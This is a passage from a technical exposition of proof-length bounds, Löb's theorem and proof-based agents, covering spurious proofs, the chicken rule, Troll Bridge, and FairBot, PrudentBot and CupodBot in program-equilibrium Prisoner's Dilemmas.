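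PA can carry out this argument too, so it has a short proof that Con(n) implies ν. Since ν has no proof of at most k symbols, Con(n) cannot have a proof much shorter than k. If e is a polynomial of degree d, n is roughly k^d, so the lower bound on the proof's length is roughly n^(1/d). For the system of Duclaux and colleagues, where d is 16, this argument gives an ε of about 1/16.

A shorter proof that a proof exists gives a stronger bound. Pudlák raised the bound to about n/log² n for systems with a rule that lets a proof name an object after showing that the object exists. The proof can then use the name instead of repeating the object's description. He thinks the same bound probably holds for some other systems that can simulate the rule.

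In *Convincing Edward Nelson that PA is consistent*, Urquhart (2018) cites this bound when discussing whether one could prove that PA has no contradiction shorter than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ symbols. If we ignore constants, the bound implies that such a proof needs at least about 10²⁹⁵ symbols.

Checking every text gives an upper bound that is exponential in n. Friedman asked whether a polynomial would do, and Pudlák showed in 1986 that it would. The usual way to prove a system consistent is to show that its axioms are true and its rules preserve truth, so it can't prove 0 = 1. PA can't express this argument in full because no formula of arithmetic defines truth for all sentences. But a proof of n symbols contains only formulas of limited complexity, and a formula can define truth up to any fixed complexity, so PA can use a suitable partial definition for each n. The hard part is showing that these definitions,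 and the proofs that they work, grow only polynomially in n.

The main bounds on the shortest proof of Con(n) within the system itself are:

| Bound | Systems |
|---|---|
| At least n^ε | Consistent extensions of a weak arithmetic, with axioms that a program can recognise quickly |
| At least about n/log² n | Systems with the naming rule |
| At most a polynomial in n | PA, the set theory ZF, and finitely axiomatised systems that can code finite sequences |
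| At most a constant times n | Finitely axiomatised systems that can code finite sequences, with the naming rule |

*Provability of Consistency* (2026) uses partial truth definitions to show, one derivation at a time, that no derivation in PA ends in a contradiction. PA can verify that this procedure works for every derivation, and the paper presents this result as a proof of PA's consistency in PA. The result doesn't conflict with Gödel's theorem, because PA proves only that for each derivation *there is a proof* that it doesn't end in a contradiction. PA would need a reflection principle that it lacks to conclude that no derivation ends in one. The result also doesn't give a program a way to certify a long search with little computation.

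Even under the linear bound, the proof may be too long for a program with a fixed budget. If proving Con(k) took 10k symbols, a program with budget k could not find the proof. The exact length also depends on the form of the proof. Freund and Pakhomov (2017), in *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency*, note that converting between the standard kinds of proof increases the length at most polynomially. A polynomial bound therefore stays polynomial after conversion, though its exponent may change. In the post *Goedel's Second*, Friedman writes that he tried in his 1979 manuscript to obtain "hard numbers" for systems close to mathematical practice, and that their status is still "rather unclear".

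### Searches in a stronger system

Proving that a search will fail seems much harder when the search uses a stronger system. To prove in PA that a search in PA+1 (PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent) will fail, a program needs a PA proof that PA+1 has no short contradiction. Pudlák asked in 1986 whether polynomial-length proofs of this kind exist, and he conjectures that they don't.

Freund and Pakhomov point out that a negative answer would imply P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly. *Adversarial Problems and the Limits of Uniform Resolution* (2025) still treats the answer as a conjecture. It contrasts a system's bounded consistency, for which the system itself has short proofs, with the "conjecturally expensive" bounded consistency of the next system up. *Toward a Characterization of Simulation Between Arithmetic Theories*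 (2026) uses the question to compare systems, defining one system as simulating another if it has polynomial-length proofs of the other's bounded consistency.

The conjecture can't extend to every stronger system. Freund and Pakhomov consider slow consistency, the axiom that for every x, if a certain function has a value at x, then the part of PA with induction restricted to level x is consistent. The function grows so fast that PA can't prove it always has a value. PA can't prove slow consistency either, so adding the axiom makes PA stronger. Yet PA has polynomial-length proofs that no proof of at most n symbols in the enlarged system reaches a contradiction. Pavel Hrubeš had earlier found artificial examples using a self-referring sentence like Rosser's. Neither result covers PA+1, whose extra axiom is stronger than slow consistency.

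*The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) considers the opposite situation, in which someone trusts only a system weaker than PA and wants to know whether a contradiction in PA is worth looking for. If the corresponding conjecture for weak systems is true, any proof this person accepts rules out only contradictions much shorter than the proof itself, so it would give them little reason to stop looking.

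### FairBot against CupodTrollBot

Duclaux and colleagues found that the results of some matches between programs depend on how short a proof of Con(n) can be. In a match, each program reads the other's code and then cooperates or defects. FairBot cooperates only if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent cooperates. CupodTrollBot searches, under the same length limit, for a proof that its opponent is a particular program called CupodBot. It defects if it finds one and otherwise cooperates. CupodTrollBot could instead compare its opponent's code with CupodBot's, but then FairBot would not have to prove that a search fails.

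FairBot is not CupodBot, so the sentence that CupodTrollBot tries to prove is false, and a sound system has no proof of it. CupodTrollBot therefore cooperates with FairBot at every budget.

It is harder to determine what FairBot does. It looks for a proof of "CupodTrollBot cooperates with me", which is true, but only because CupodTrollBot's search fails. FairBot therefore needs a proof of at most k symbols that a search with budget k fails.

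Duclaux and colleagues show that if FairBot's proof fits within k symbols, their system S can prove Con(k − O(log k)) in k + O(log² k) symbols. O(log k) means at most a constant times log k, and O(log² k) is defined similarly. The proof of Con consists of FairBot's proof plus a few lines in which the number k is written out. So for large k, a proof of about k symbols would establish that S has no proof of a contradiction in up to about k symbols.

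Nobody knows whether such a proof exists. The lower bound n^ε doesn't rule it out, but a polynomial upper bound isn't enough to show that it exists. AntiBot doesn't answer the question either, because CupodTrollBot searches for a proof of a sentence that S can easily refute.

Both programs cooperate if the proof fits; otherwise, FairBot defects against a program that cooperates with it. Duclaux and colleagues use the term *hinge* for the statement that a match's proof fits. They proved the outcomes of 69 of the 78 pairings among twelve programs (including each program with itself), and the other nine depend on hinges. In their main results they assume that the certificates don't fit, and they repeat the analysis with the opposite assumption.

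In one of these nine matches, FairBot plays DBot, which first simulates how FairBot would play against DefectBot, a program that always defects. DBot defects if the simulated FairBot cooperates, and otherwise cooperates. FairBot can't find a proof that DefectBot cooperates, so it defects in the simulation and DBot cooperates with it. But to prove that DBot will cooperate, FairBot must prove that its own search against DefectBot will fail.

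Another match has two hinges. CupodBot defects if it proves that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates. CIMCIC cooperates if it proves that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. Critch and his co-authors had left three possible outcomes open in 2022. Duclaux and colleagues show what decides between them:

- If CIMCIC's proof fits within its budget, both cooperate.
- If CIMCIC's proof doesn't fit but CupodBot's proof that CIMCIC defects does, both defect.
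- If neither proof fits, CupodBot cooperates and CIMCIC defects.

The uncertainty arises because the two programs have the same budget, and giving one of them a larger budget can remove it. If CupodTrollBot still has budget k but FairBot's budget is a sufficiently high power of k, Pudlák's polynomial bound for PA implies that the certificate fits within FairBot's budget. FairBot then finds it and both programs cooperate.

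### Searches without a limit

If PA is consistent, it can't prove that an unlimited search for a PA proof will fail, however large the budget for finding a proof of failure. A PA proof that the search for φ fails would prove ¬□φ, which implies that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

The unlimited version of AntiBot is the program with the equation p ↔ □¬p, which returns 0 although PA can't prove that it does. If AntiBot's search is limited to proofs of at most k symbols, PA can prove that it returns 0, but the proof takes more than k symbols.

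Pudlák notes that Gödel's theorem also follows from Friedman's bound. If PA proved "for all n, Con(n)" as a single sentence, substituting a particular n would add only about log n symbols to the proof. For large n, the resulting proof of Con(n) would be shorter than n^ε, which Friedman's bound rules out.

In the unlimited setting, a program can instead search in a stronger system, as PrudentBot does with PA+1. With budgets, a programmer could similarly design FairBot to search in S plus the axiom that S is consistent. That axiom yields Con(k) for S in about log k symbols, so for large k FairBot would find the certificate against CupodTrollBot. If the opponent also searched in the stronger system, FairBot would again lack a short certificate. Duclaux and colleagues write that with budgets there is "no stronger system to move to, only a larger budget", which is true of their programs because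 they all search for proofs in S.

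## Choosing an action by proving what would follow from it

Program A gets no reward for either output. Slepnev added payoffs in a 2010 post, *What a reduction of “could” could look like*. A program called `agent()` outputs a number that stands for an action, and a second program, `world()`, calls `agent()` and outputs a payoff. Both are deterministic, and `agent()` has the source code of both. The programmer wants `agent()` to get the highest possible payoff from many different worlds, without knowing those worlds in advance.

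A deterministic program takes only one action, so the payoff of any other action has no obvious meaning. Slepnev's procedure replaces the question "what would happen if I took action a?" with a search for proofs of "if `agent()` outputs a, then `world()` outputs u". The program checks all proofs up to a fixed length and outputs the action with the highest u it has proved. This is a version of updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. In UDT, an agent works out what follows if its algorithm gives a certain output everywhere it runs.

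### Newcomb's problem

Slepnev's example is Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory. A player can take a closed box, or take both the closed box and an open one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected the player to leave the open box, and otherwise nothing. In the program, action 1 is to take only the closed box and action 2 is to take both:

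```
def world():
    open_box = 1000
    closed_box = 1000000 if agent() == 1 else 0   # the prediction
    if agent() == 1: return closed_box            # the choice
    return closed_box + open_box
```

There are short proofs that the payoff is 1,000,000 if `agent()` returns 1, and 1,000 if it returns 2. Each proof substitutes the returned value for `agent()`, so it doesn't use the code of `agent()`.

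If PA is consistent, none of the many other proofs the program searches can lead it to the wrong action. The program takes the action named in the winning conditional, which makes the "if" part of that conditional true. Given consistency, the "then" part is true as well, so `world()` outputs the winning payoff. That payoff is at least 1,000,000, because the search found the conditional for action 1. Only action 1 pays that much, so the program takes only the closed box.

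For the same reason, the program won't find a short proof that it does not output 2. A few more lines would turn such a proof into a proof that action 2 yields a billion, since anything follows from a false supposition. The program would then have to take an action that actually yields at least a billion, and there is none. One reader asked why the program couldn't use this reasoning to prove that it won't output 2, which would lead to a contradiction. It can't because the reasoning assumes that PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove.

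Another reader asked what the proofs add, since one could replace each call to `agent()` with a constant, run `world()` and keep the constant that gives the best result. Slepnev conceded that the proofs add little when the calls are easy to find. But if `world()` contains a differently written program that provably returns the same value as `agent()`, the proof search takes this into account without anyone pointing out the copy.

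### The choice between 5 and 10 dollars

A logical conditional is true whenever its "if" part is false, so relying on one to predict what would happen is risky. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, gives the example of an agent choosing between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. The agent gets whichever bill it takes. If it is going to take the $5, then "if I take the $10, I get $0" is true, and so is "if I take the $10, I get a million dollars".

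An agent that acted on true conditionals, whether or not they had proofs, could therefore choose a much worse action. A reader of Slepnev's post imagined a world that pays 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2. The agent in this world has a faulty module that outputs "action 1 pays 1" and "action 2 pays 5". It takes action 2 and gets 5, so both conditionals are true.

Requiring proofs doesn't always help. Demski and Garrabrant's example is, in outline:

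```
def agent():
    for x, y in pairs_with_x_above_y:     # x and y are 0, 5 or 10
        if proves("if agent() is 5, world() is x, and
                   if agent() is 10, world() is y", k):
            return 5
    return 10
```

If k is large enough, the program takes the $5, even though it does so only if it has a proof that the $5 pays more. Let P be the sentence "if `agent()` is 5, then `world()` is 5, and if `agent()` is 10, then `world()` is 0".

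1. Suppose P has a proof of at most k symbols.
2. The search then succeeds, with this proof or another, and `agent()` returns 5.
3. The world pays 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent does not return 10, so the second half of P is true because its "if" part is false.
5. So if P has a proof within the budget, P is true. PA can verify this from the code.
6. By the bounded form of Löb's theorem, P has such a proof when k is large enough. The search succeeds and the agent takes the $5.

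This program works the same way as program A. Given the code of `world()`, P is equivalent to "`agent()` returns 5", because if the agent returned 10 it would get 10, not 0. The other pairs with x above y contradict the code of `world()` whichever bill the agent takes. So the program returns 5 if it finds a proof that it returns 5, and otherwise returns 10.

The proof of P is a *spurious proof*. Every step is valid, but the conclusion that taking the $10 has a bad result is true only because the agent doesn't take the $10.

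Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated" by making 10 the default and 5 the action that needs a proof. A fairer program would try short proofs first and act on the first one that gave a payoff for each action. Here it would take the $10, since the natural proof is very short. But if `world()` did a long calculation before paying out the 10, the natural proof would have to include the steps of that calculation, while the spurious proof could leave them out and might be found first.

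In the earlier *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, Slepnev, writing as cousin_it (2012), constructed a case in which the agent never receives the natural proof. He credits Benja Fallenstein with first pointing out the danger. Here action 1 pays 5 and any other action pays 10. A separate program, Q, supplies a proof, and the agent takes the recommended action if the proof is valid. Q searches only for a proof of the sentence X, "if the agent takes action 1 when given Q's proof, it gets 5, and if it does anything else, it gets at most 5". If X has a proof, then Q finds it, the agent takes action 1, and X is true. By Löb's theorem, X therefore has a proof.

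The agent in this example checks Q's proof correctly and still loses $5. Vladimir Nesov commented that Q differs from an ordinary prover only by ignoring natural proofs, and that if you take such a prover seriously, "it can argue you into doing anything at all".

### The chicken rule

Slepnev's original procedure avoids these traps by looking at every proof within its limit before it chooses. But the programmer has to pick the limit, and nothing in the code of `world()` determines how high it must be. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), Slepnev calls it a "magic constant". The post removes the limit by giving the agent a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers whether any ordinary program halts. The agent can use it to learn whether a sentence has a proof of any length. The agent then follows three steps:

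1. If the formal system proves that the agent won't take some action, take that action at once.
2. For each action a, find a payoff u such that the system proves "if the agent takes a, the payoff is u". If there is none for some action, give up.
3. Take the action with the highest payoff.

Step 1, which Nesov had devised earlier that year, is the *chicken rule*, also known as "playing chicken with the universe". If the system proves that the agent won't take an action, step 1 makes the agent take that action or another that the system has also proved the agent won't take. The system has then proved something false, so a sound system never proves that the agent won't take an action. Slepnev at first wrote that such a proof would make the system inconsistent, but a reader pointed out that it would only make the system unsound. For ordinary halting programs, consistency is enough to rule out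 such a proof, but PA can't always trace the run of a program that uses an oracle.

In the choice between the bills, the system easily proves that taking the $10 pays 10. If it also proved that taking the $10 pays 0, it could combine the two conditionals to prove that the agent doesn't take the $10, and the rule excludes such a proof. Only the natural conditionals can be proved, so the agent takes the $10.

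The chain of worlds from provability logic shows how this works. *From halting oracles to modal logic* is a tutorial on translating oracle agents into that logic. Suppose that step 1 checks the $5 before the $10:

| | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills that PA proves untaken | $5 and $10 | $10 | none |
| Bill the agent takes | $5 | $10 | $10 |

At world 0, PA proves everything, so the agent takes the first bill it checks. At world 1, PA proves whatever holds at world 0, including that the agent doesn't take the $10, so the agent takes the $10. From world 2 upward, PA doesn't prove of either bill that the agent won't take it, so the agent compares payoffs normally.

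The agent now takes each bill at some world, so neither conditional is true merely because its "if" part is false everywhere. However, it takes the $5 only at world 0, where PA is inconsistent, so its conclusion about the $5 comes from that world alone. This does no harm here because the payoff doesn't depend on whether PA is consistent.

### What the rule costs

No computer has a halting oracle, so a real program would have to apply the rule with limits on proof length, say m symbols for proofs about payoffs and k symbols for proofs that it won't take an action. A spurious proof and a natural proof about the same action can be combined into a proof that the agent doesn't take it, with at most 2m symbols plus a few lines. If k is at least that large, step 1 finds this proof. But the natural proofs must still fit within m symbols, so the program still depends on a magic constant. If one of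 them doesn't fit, the agent may find no payoff for that action.

Even with an oracle, the system must be able to prove a payoff for every action. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, note that it may fail to do so when other agents are searching for proofs about it. They also show that the protection covers only an agent's judgement of its own actions. Their version tries the best outcome first and takes the first action that provably leads to it, so it needs no separate chicken rule. Suppose someone uses this method to find the best action for a program that always outputs Low, where High pays 3, Medium 2 and Low 1. PA proves that the program never outputs Medium, so it also proves "if it outputs Medium, the payoff is 3". If the method tries Medium before High, it wrongly picks Medium.

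The chicken rule also seems an odd design, since it deliberately stops the agent from knowing what it will do. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, calls this sabotaging the agent's self-knowledge, and doubts whether an agent that could rewrite its code would keep the rule. But he also proves that something like it is unavoidable for agents with an oracle that test possible payoffs for each action in a fixed order and store the first one that PA proves. If such an agent tests 5 first for the $5 bill and 0 first for the $10 bill, it takes the $5. To guarantee the best action in every case, it must test the highest possible payoff first for every action. This has the same effect as the chicken rule, because a proof that the agent won't take an action would make that action look as good as possible.

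Adding some uncertainty instead may not prevent the mistake. People often suggest this because no agent can be sure that its hardware works, but Demski and Garrabrant reply that an agent that is 95% sure it faces the choice between the bills can still make the same mistake within that 95%. Uncertainty can also lead to absurd expectations. An agent that always goes left might expect to go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, and so reject going right because it associates that action with being broken.

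An agent could also take random actions now and then and learn from the results. However, a random action may have different consequences from a deliberate policy. In one example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its code. A rare random theft might go unpunished, but the agent wouldn't get the job if its policy were to steal.

### Troll Bridge

Even with the chicken rule, Löb's theorem can lead an agent to reject a good action. Abram Demski describes such a case in the post *Troll Bridge* and credits the result to Sam Eisenstat. An agent can cross a bridge or stay where it is. Staying has a utility of 0, and crossing has a utility of 10 if PA is consistent. If PA is inconsistent, a troll blows up the bridge when the agent crosses, and the utility is −10. In the story, the troll punishes agents that cross "for a dumb reason", such as faulty logic.

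Consider a simple agent, modelled on Eisenstat's original, that crosses if PA proves "if I cross, the payoff is 10", and otherwise stays. It has a chicken rule built in, because a proof that it won't cross would also prove this conditional and make it cross. Let D be the sentence "if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10". The argument runs:

1. Suppose that D has a proof and that the agent crosses.
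2. By its code, the agent crosses only if "if I cross, the payoff is 10" has a proof too.
3. The payoff can't be both 10 and −10, so PA proves that the agent does not cross.
4. PA can also confirm that the proof in line 2 exists, so it proves that the agent crosses.
5. PA is therefore inconsistent. The troll blows up the bridge, and the payoff is −10.
6. So if D has a proof, D is true. PA can carry out this whole argument, and by Löb's theorem it proves D.

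If PA is consistent, it can't also prove that crossing yields 10, so the agent stays. If the agent had crossed, the troll would not have destroyed the bridge.

On the chain of worlds, the agent crosses only at world 0, where every search succeeds and PA is inconsistent. The bridge explodes there, so at every higher world PA fails to prove that crossing yields 10, and the agent stays. The agent's only evidence about crossing therefore comes from a world where PA is inconsistent. The same oddity was harmless with the two bills, but here the troll makes the payoff depend on whether PA is consistent.

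Demski doesn't object to the decision itself in this version, since an agent that acts only on proofs can't prove PA consistent and so can't prove the bridge safe. But it is strange that the agent is certain the bridge would explode, when it ought to be unsure.

In a second version, the agent gives probability 0 to anything PA refutes, takes any action whose probability is 0, and otherwise maximises expected payoff, staying if there is a tie. The troll now blows up the bridge if the agent's reason for crossing is that crossing had probability 0. Suppose D has a proof and the agent crosses. The agent can't have crossed to maximise expected payoff, because the expected payoff of crossing is −10. It must have crossed because of the zero-probability rule, so the bridge explodes. Löb's theorem again gives a proof of D.

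This agent refuses to cross however confident it is in its own logic. It doesn't weigh the risk at all, so it would refuse even if the explosion lowered its utility by only 0.000001. Demski reports that learning doesn't fix the problem either, if the troll also punishes random crossings. An agent that learns to estimate the truth of mathematical statements could cross successfully many times, gaining 10 each time, until it finds the proof and stops.

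### Is the agent's reasoning wrong?

Some readers thought that the agent reasons correctly. One argued roughly that if the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is good, which means it has proved its own consistency and is therefore inconsistent, so the bridge will explode. Another added that anyone who knew the agent's code and saw it step onto the bridge should expect an explosion. This is right as a statement about the agent, since PA proves D. The dispute is over whether the agent should use D to decide.

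Demski compared the argument to a mistake in chess. A player sees that sacrificing the queen forces checkmate in four moves. But the player then reasons that only poor players sacrifice their queen, and that a poor player would bungle the next moves, so the sacrifice must be bad. The player is treating the move as evidence about their own skill before working out what the move does.

In the discussion that followed, Demski conceded part of the point. Players who already have reason to think that a move is typical of their bad days may sensibly expect to play badly after it. The reasoning goes wrong when the only reason to call the move bad is a prediction that depends on calling it bad. Demski accepted that the proof-based agent might be reasoning sanely, but not the probabilistic agent, which had no prior reason to think crossing was foolish. That distinction seems right, because only the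 probabilistic agent could have crossed as a calculated risk.

If D is a theorem but a bad basis for a decision, then proved conditionals don't correctly describe what would happen if the agent acted differently. In the original version, *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, Eisenstat calls the argument "causally backwards". It goes from the crossing to its cause, the successful proof search, and from there to the inconsistency of PA. In a causal model, one evaluates an action by cutting its links to its causes and following only its effects. Logic has no accepted equivalent of this, and Soares and Fallenstein found it unclear how "changing" one logical fact should affect others.

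Scott Garrabrant had conjectured that proof length could be used to distinguish real consequences from spurious ones, since real ones should have much shorter proofs. In Eisenstat's example, which was designed to refute this, the bad conditional about crossing has the shorter proof. If the agent searches only proofs of at most n symbols, PA proves the bad conditional in a number of symbols proportional to log n. PA also proves the good conditional, by tracing the agent's computation to show that it doesn't cross, but that proof has to be longer than n symbols.

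An agent could instead treat its expectations about what would happen as basic, without deriving them from proofs. Causal decision theory also relies on such judgements. As Kocurek explains in *Counterpossibles, FDT, and Artificial Agents*, it recommends the act that would be most likely to lead to good results if the agent performed it. An agent of this kind could prove that crossing yields −10 and still expect 10 from it. It would then cross, so PA could no longer derive the premise that Löb's theorem requires.

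In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), however, Demski argues that if an agent's expectations about what would follow from an action differ from its conditional expectations given that action, someone can offer it a set of bets on which it is sure to lose. He proposes a compromise in which the agent learns the two separately, so that they agree in situations that actually arise but can differ under a supposition such as "suppose D has a proof". Under that supposition the agent still crosses and gets 10, so the Löbian argument fails. PA then never proves D, and the two kinds of expectation never conflict. Demski had not yet constructed an agent that works this way.

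## Two programs that prove statements about each other

When two programs both search for proofs before acting, each program's output may depend on what it can prove about the other's. The usual test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player either cooperates (C) or defects (D). Critch uses these payoffs, with the row player's first:

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **D** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

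A player gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other player does. Two players who meet only once therefore both defect and get 1 each, though they would get 2 each if both cooperated.

In the version for programs, each player submits a program, which receives the other program's source code and then outputs C or D. Moshe Tennenholtz (2004) called a pair of programs a *program equilibrium* if neither player could do better by changing only their own program.

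### Cooperating only with an exact copy

Tennenholtz's example program cooperates if the opponent's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee had found the same program in the 1980s. Two copies cooperate with each other. If one player submits a different program instead, the other player's copy defects and the first player gets at most 1, so the pair of copies is a program equilibrium.

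But an irrelevant change, such as an added comment, makes two such programs defect against each other. The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld told Filan in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* that one programmer might write "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect", and another "if they differ, defect, otherwise cooperate". These programs express the same idea but defect against each other. A programmer could add a list of approved opponents, but Barasz and colleagues object that all the reasoning about whom to trust would then happen outside the program.

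### FairBot

FairBot looks at what the opponent does instead of how its code is written:

```
def FairBot(opponent):
    if proves("opponent cooperates with FairBot", k): return C
    return D
```

When FairBot faces an identical copy, it is program A with C in place of 1 and D in place of 0. Let φ be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". PA proves φ ↔ □ₖφ from the code, so, by the bounded form of Löb's theorem, φ has a proof of at most k symbols when k is large enough. Both copies then find a proof and cooperate. Slepnev first proved the version without length limits, in an unpublished draft.

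Critch had seen dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists try to predict what the programs would do, and he reports that all of them got it wrong at first, as he did. Most thought that each program would wait for the other to move first until both searches ran out. Some answered "cooperate", but for the wrong reason, that cooperating would be better for both. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* reports that in later talks to about 100 graduate students and faculty, around 95% still predicted defection after five minutes of group discussion.

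FairBot is also *unexploitable*, meaning that it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. It cooperates only after proving that the opponent cooperates, and a sound system proves only true statements. A player facing FairBot therefore gets at most 2. Two FairBots with a large enough budget each get 2, so they form a program equilibrium.

No program can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates with it. Critch considers an objection to this from causal decision theory. If two FairBots run in separate rooms and print their answers at the same time, neither output affects the other, so one of them might seem able to gain by printing D. But a program that printed D would have different code, and the other FairBot would have read that code.

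### Different programs and different proof systems

The argument for identical copies uses a single sentence for both players. To show that identity isn't essential, Barasz and colleagues treat the players as two separate implementations, FairBot₁ and FairBot₂. Let α be "FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂" and β be "FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁". With no limit on proof length, PA proves:

1. □β → α and □α → β, from the two programs' code.
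2. □(α ∧ β) → (□α ∧ □β), because a proof of both sentences yields a proof of each.
3. □(α ∧ β) → (α ∧ β), from lines 1 and 2.
4. α ∧ β, by Löb's theorem.

The programs can be in different languages and code proofs as numbers in different ways, as long as PA can prove line 1.

Slepnev's second problem, in *AI cooperation in practice*, also gives the programs different proof systems and different length limits. Each program searches for a proof that both programs output the same value, and cooperates if it finds one. Such a proof is trivial for identical copies, since the same program with the same input gives the same output, but it requires Löb's theorem for different programs.

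Slepnev's solution redefines "proved" to mean "proved by both systems". Let E be "the two programs output the same value". If both systems prove E within the limits, both programs find a proof and cooperate, which makes E true. Each system can prove this implication from the two programs' code. The combined notion of proof satisfies the three provability conditions, because each system can check any given proof in the other. The proof of Löb's theorem therefore still works, and both systems prove E. Neither program has to assume that the other's proof system is reliable, because it only has to establish what the other program does when it finds a proof.

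The two systems may even contradict each other. In an example from Barasz and colleagues, one FairBot searches for proofs in PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent, and the other in PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. Both systems include PA, which is enough to prove that the two FairBots cooperate.

The first of these FairBots is less safe against other opponents, though. Suppose an idealised opponent cooperates only if PA is inconsistent. The FairBot with the false axiom proves that this opponent will cooperate, so it cooperates and is exploited. An opponent that always halts can't exploit it in this way, because a consistent extension of PA proves nothing false about the output of such a program.

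### Critch's condition for programs with budgets

A proof about an opponent normally has to include the opponent's code, which may be longer than a fixed limit on proof length. Critch therefore makes the limit increase with the length of that code. Let ℓ be the length of the code and G an increasing function. A program with parameter k is *G-fair* if the proof system can show that the program cooperates whenever there is a proof, of at most k + G(ℓ) symbols, that the opponent cooperates with it.

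Critch's theorem states that if G grows fast enough, any two G-fair programs cooperate with each other once both their parameters exceed some threshold, even if the parameters are far apart. "Fast enough" means that G(ℓ) is greater than 6f(2^ℓ), where f(k) grows more slowly than k but faster than e(c log k) for every constant c. As before, e(a) is the length needed to prove that a proof of *a* symbols exists. If e is linear, f(k) can be (log k)², so any G(ℓ) above 6ℓ² is enough.

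The proof applies the bounded form of Löb's theorem to the sentence p(k), "for all m and n above k, the two programs with parameters m and n cooperate". Suppose p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) symbols. Substituting particular values of m and n gives a proof that those two programs cooperate, which is longer mainly because m and n must be written out. A program with parameter m has at least about log m symbols of code, so the extra allowance G(ℓ) covers the added length. Both programs then find their proofs and cooperate, which makes p(k) true. Critch's 2026 correction to his theorem matters here too, but PA can prove the required inequalities when e and G are known polynomials.

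G-fairness requires a program to cooperate when it has a proof, but also allows it to cooperate without one. CooperateBot, which always cooperates, is therefore G-fair for every G, although any opponent can exploit it. Since the theorem covers exploitable programs too, showing that a program is unexploitable requires a separate argument.

### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 2, when it could have defected and got 3. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this loss. It has no length limits, and it cooperates only if both of these conditions hold:

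- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1, which is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

CooperateBot fails the second test because it cooperates even with DefectBot. FairBot passes, but only because the test uses PA+1. FairBot defects against DefectBot because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. As with other unlimited searches, PA can't prove that this one fails, but PA+1 can. The chain of worlds from provability logic shows which system each result needs:

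| Statement | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 and above | Weakest system that proves it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot defects against DefectBot | false | true | true | PA+1 |
| PrudentBot defects against DefectBot | false | true | true | PA+1 |
| PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot | false | false | true | PA+2 |
| PrudentBot and FairBot both cooperate | true | true | true | PA |
| Two PrudentBots both cooperate | true | true | true | PA |

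If PrudentBot ran both tests in PA, FairBot and a copy of PrudentBot would fail the second test, so PrudentBot would defect against them. Using a system stronger than PA+1 for the second test would let PrudentBot cooperate with more programs without making it less safe.

Barasz and colleagues prove that a program of this type can achieve mutual cooperation with FairBot and still defect against CooperateBot only if it considers how its opponent treats a third program.

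Oesterheld is less sure that a program should defect against CooperateBot. In his conversation with Filan, he described a player who chooses at random from a list of programs. CooperateBot is first on the list, and each later program cooperates only if the opponent would cooperate with the one before it. Defecting against CooperateBot gains a point if CooperateBot is chosen, but it also means that the next program on the list would defect if chosen. PrudentBot's policy of defecting makes more sense against an opponent that nobody designed strategically, such as a rock with "cooperate" written on it.

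With a limited proof budget, PrudentBot does much worse than in the unlimited theory, unless failed searches have short certificates. Duclaux and colleagues built a bounded PrudentBot that runs both tests in their system S with budget k, and worked out the results of its matches against 14 programs, including itself, for large k. It achieves mutual cooperation with four of them, including FairBot and a copy of itself, if the certificates fit within the budget, and with none if they don't.

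### CupodBot and the symmetry argument

CupodBot, short for "Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection", is FairBot with the two actions exchanged:

```
def CupodBot(opponent):
    if proves("opponent defects against CupodBot", k): return D
    return C
```

Two CupodBots with a large enough budget defect against each other, even though CupodBot seems kinder than FairBot because it cooperates by default. If the proof system is sound, CupodBot never defects against an opponent that cooperates with it. The argument for mutual defection is the same as the argument for two FairBots, except that Löb's theorem now confirms the output D. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* applies this result to organisations that can inspect each other's rules. If they cooperate only because they know too little to predict defection, becoming more transparent could lead both to defect. The paper suggests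 that they adopt policies more like FairBot's before becoming more transparent.

The paper also conjectures that when FairBot meets CupodBot with the same large budget, FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. The symmetry between the programs suggests that they take opposite actions. The paper points out that it doesn't quite prove this, because exchanging C and D in the programs doesn't exchange them inside the proof checker.

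Duclaux and colleagues made the argument work by choosing a symmetric proof system. Because S doesn't fix which action is 0 and which is 1, swapping the two action constants throughout a proof gives another valid proof. It has the same length, since every symbol counts as one. The rest of the argument is short:

1. FairBot looks for a proof of "CupodBot cooperates with FairBot".
2. Swapping the actions, including those inside the programs, turns this sentence into "FairBot defects against CupodBot", which is what CupodBot tries to prove.
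3. One sentence has a proof of at most k symbols exactly when the other does, so both searches succeed or both fail.
4. If both succeeded, FairBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect. But FairBot is unexploitable, so this can't happen.
5. Both searches fail. FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

Line 2 requires some care because swapping the constants would not change an ordinary code number for FairBot, so a sentence using that number would still be about FairBot. Duclaux and colleagues therefore give FairBot and CupodBot a single shared number, together with an instruction that uses the two constants to fill in the actions. Swapping the constants then turns the name of one program into the name of the other.

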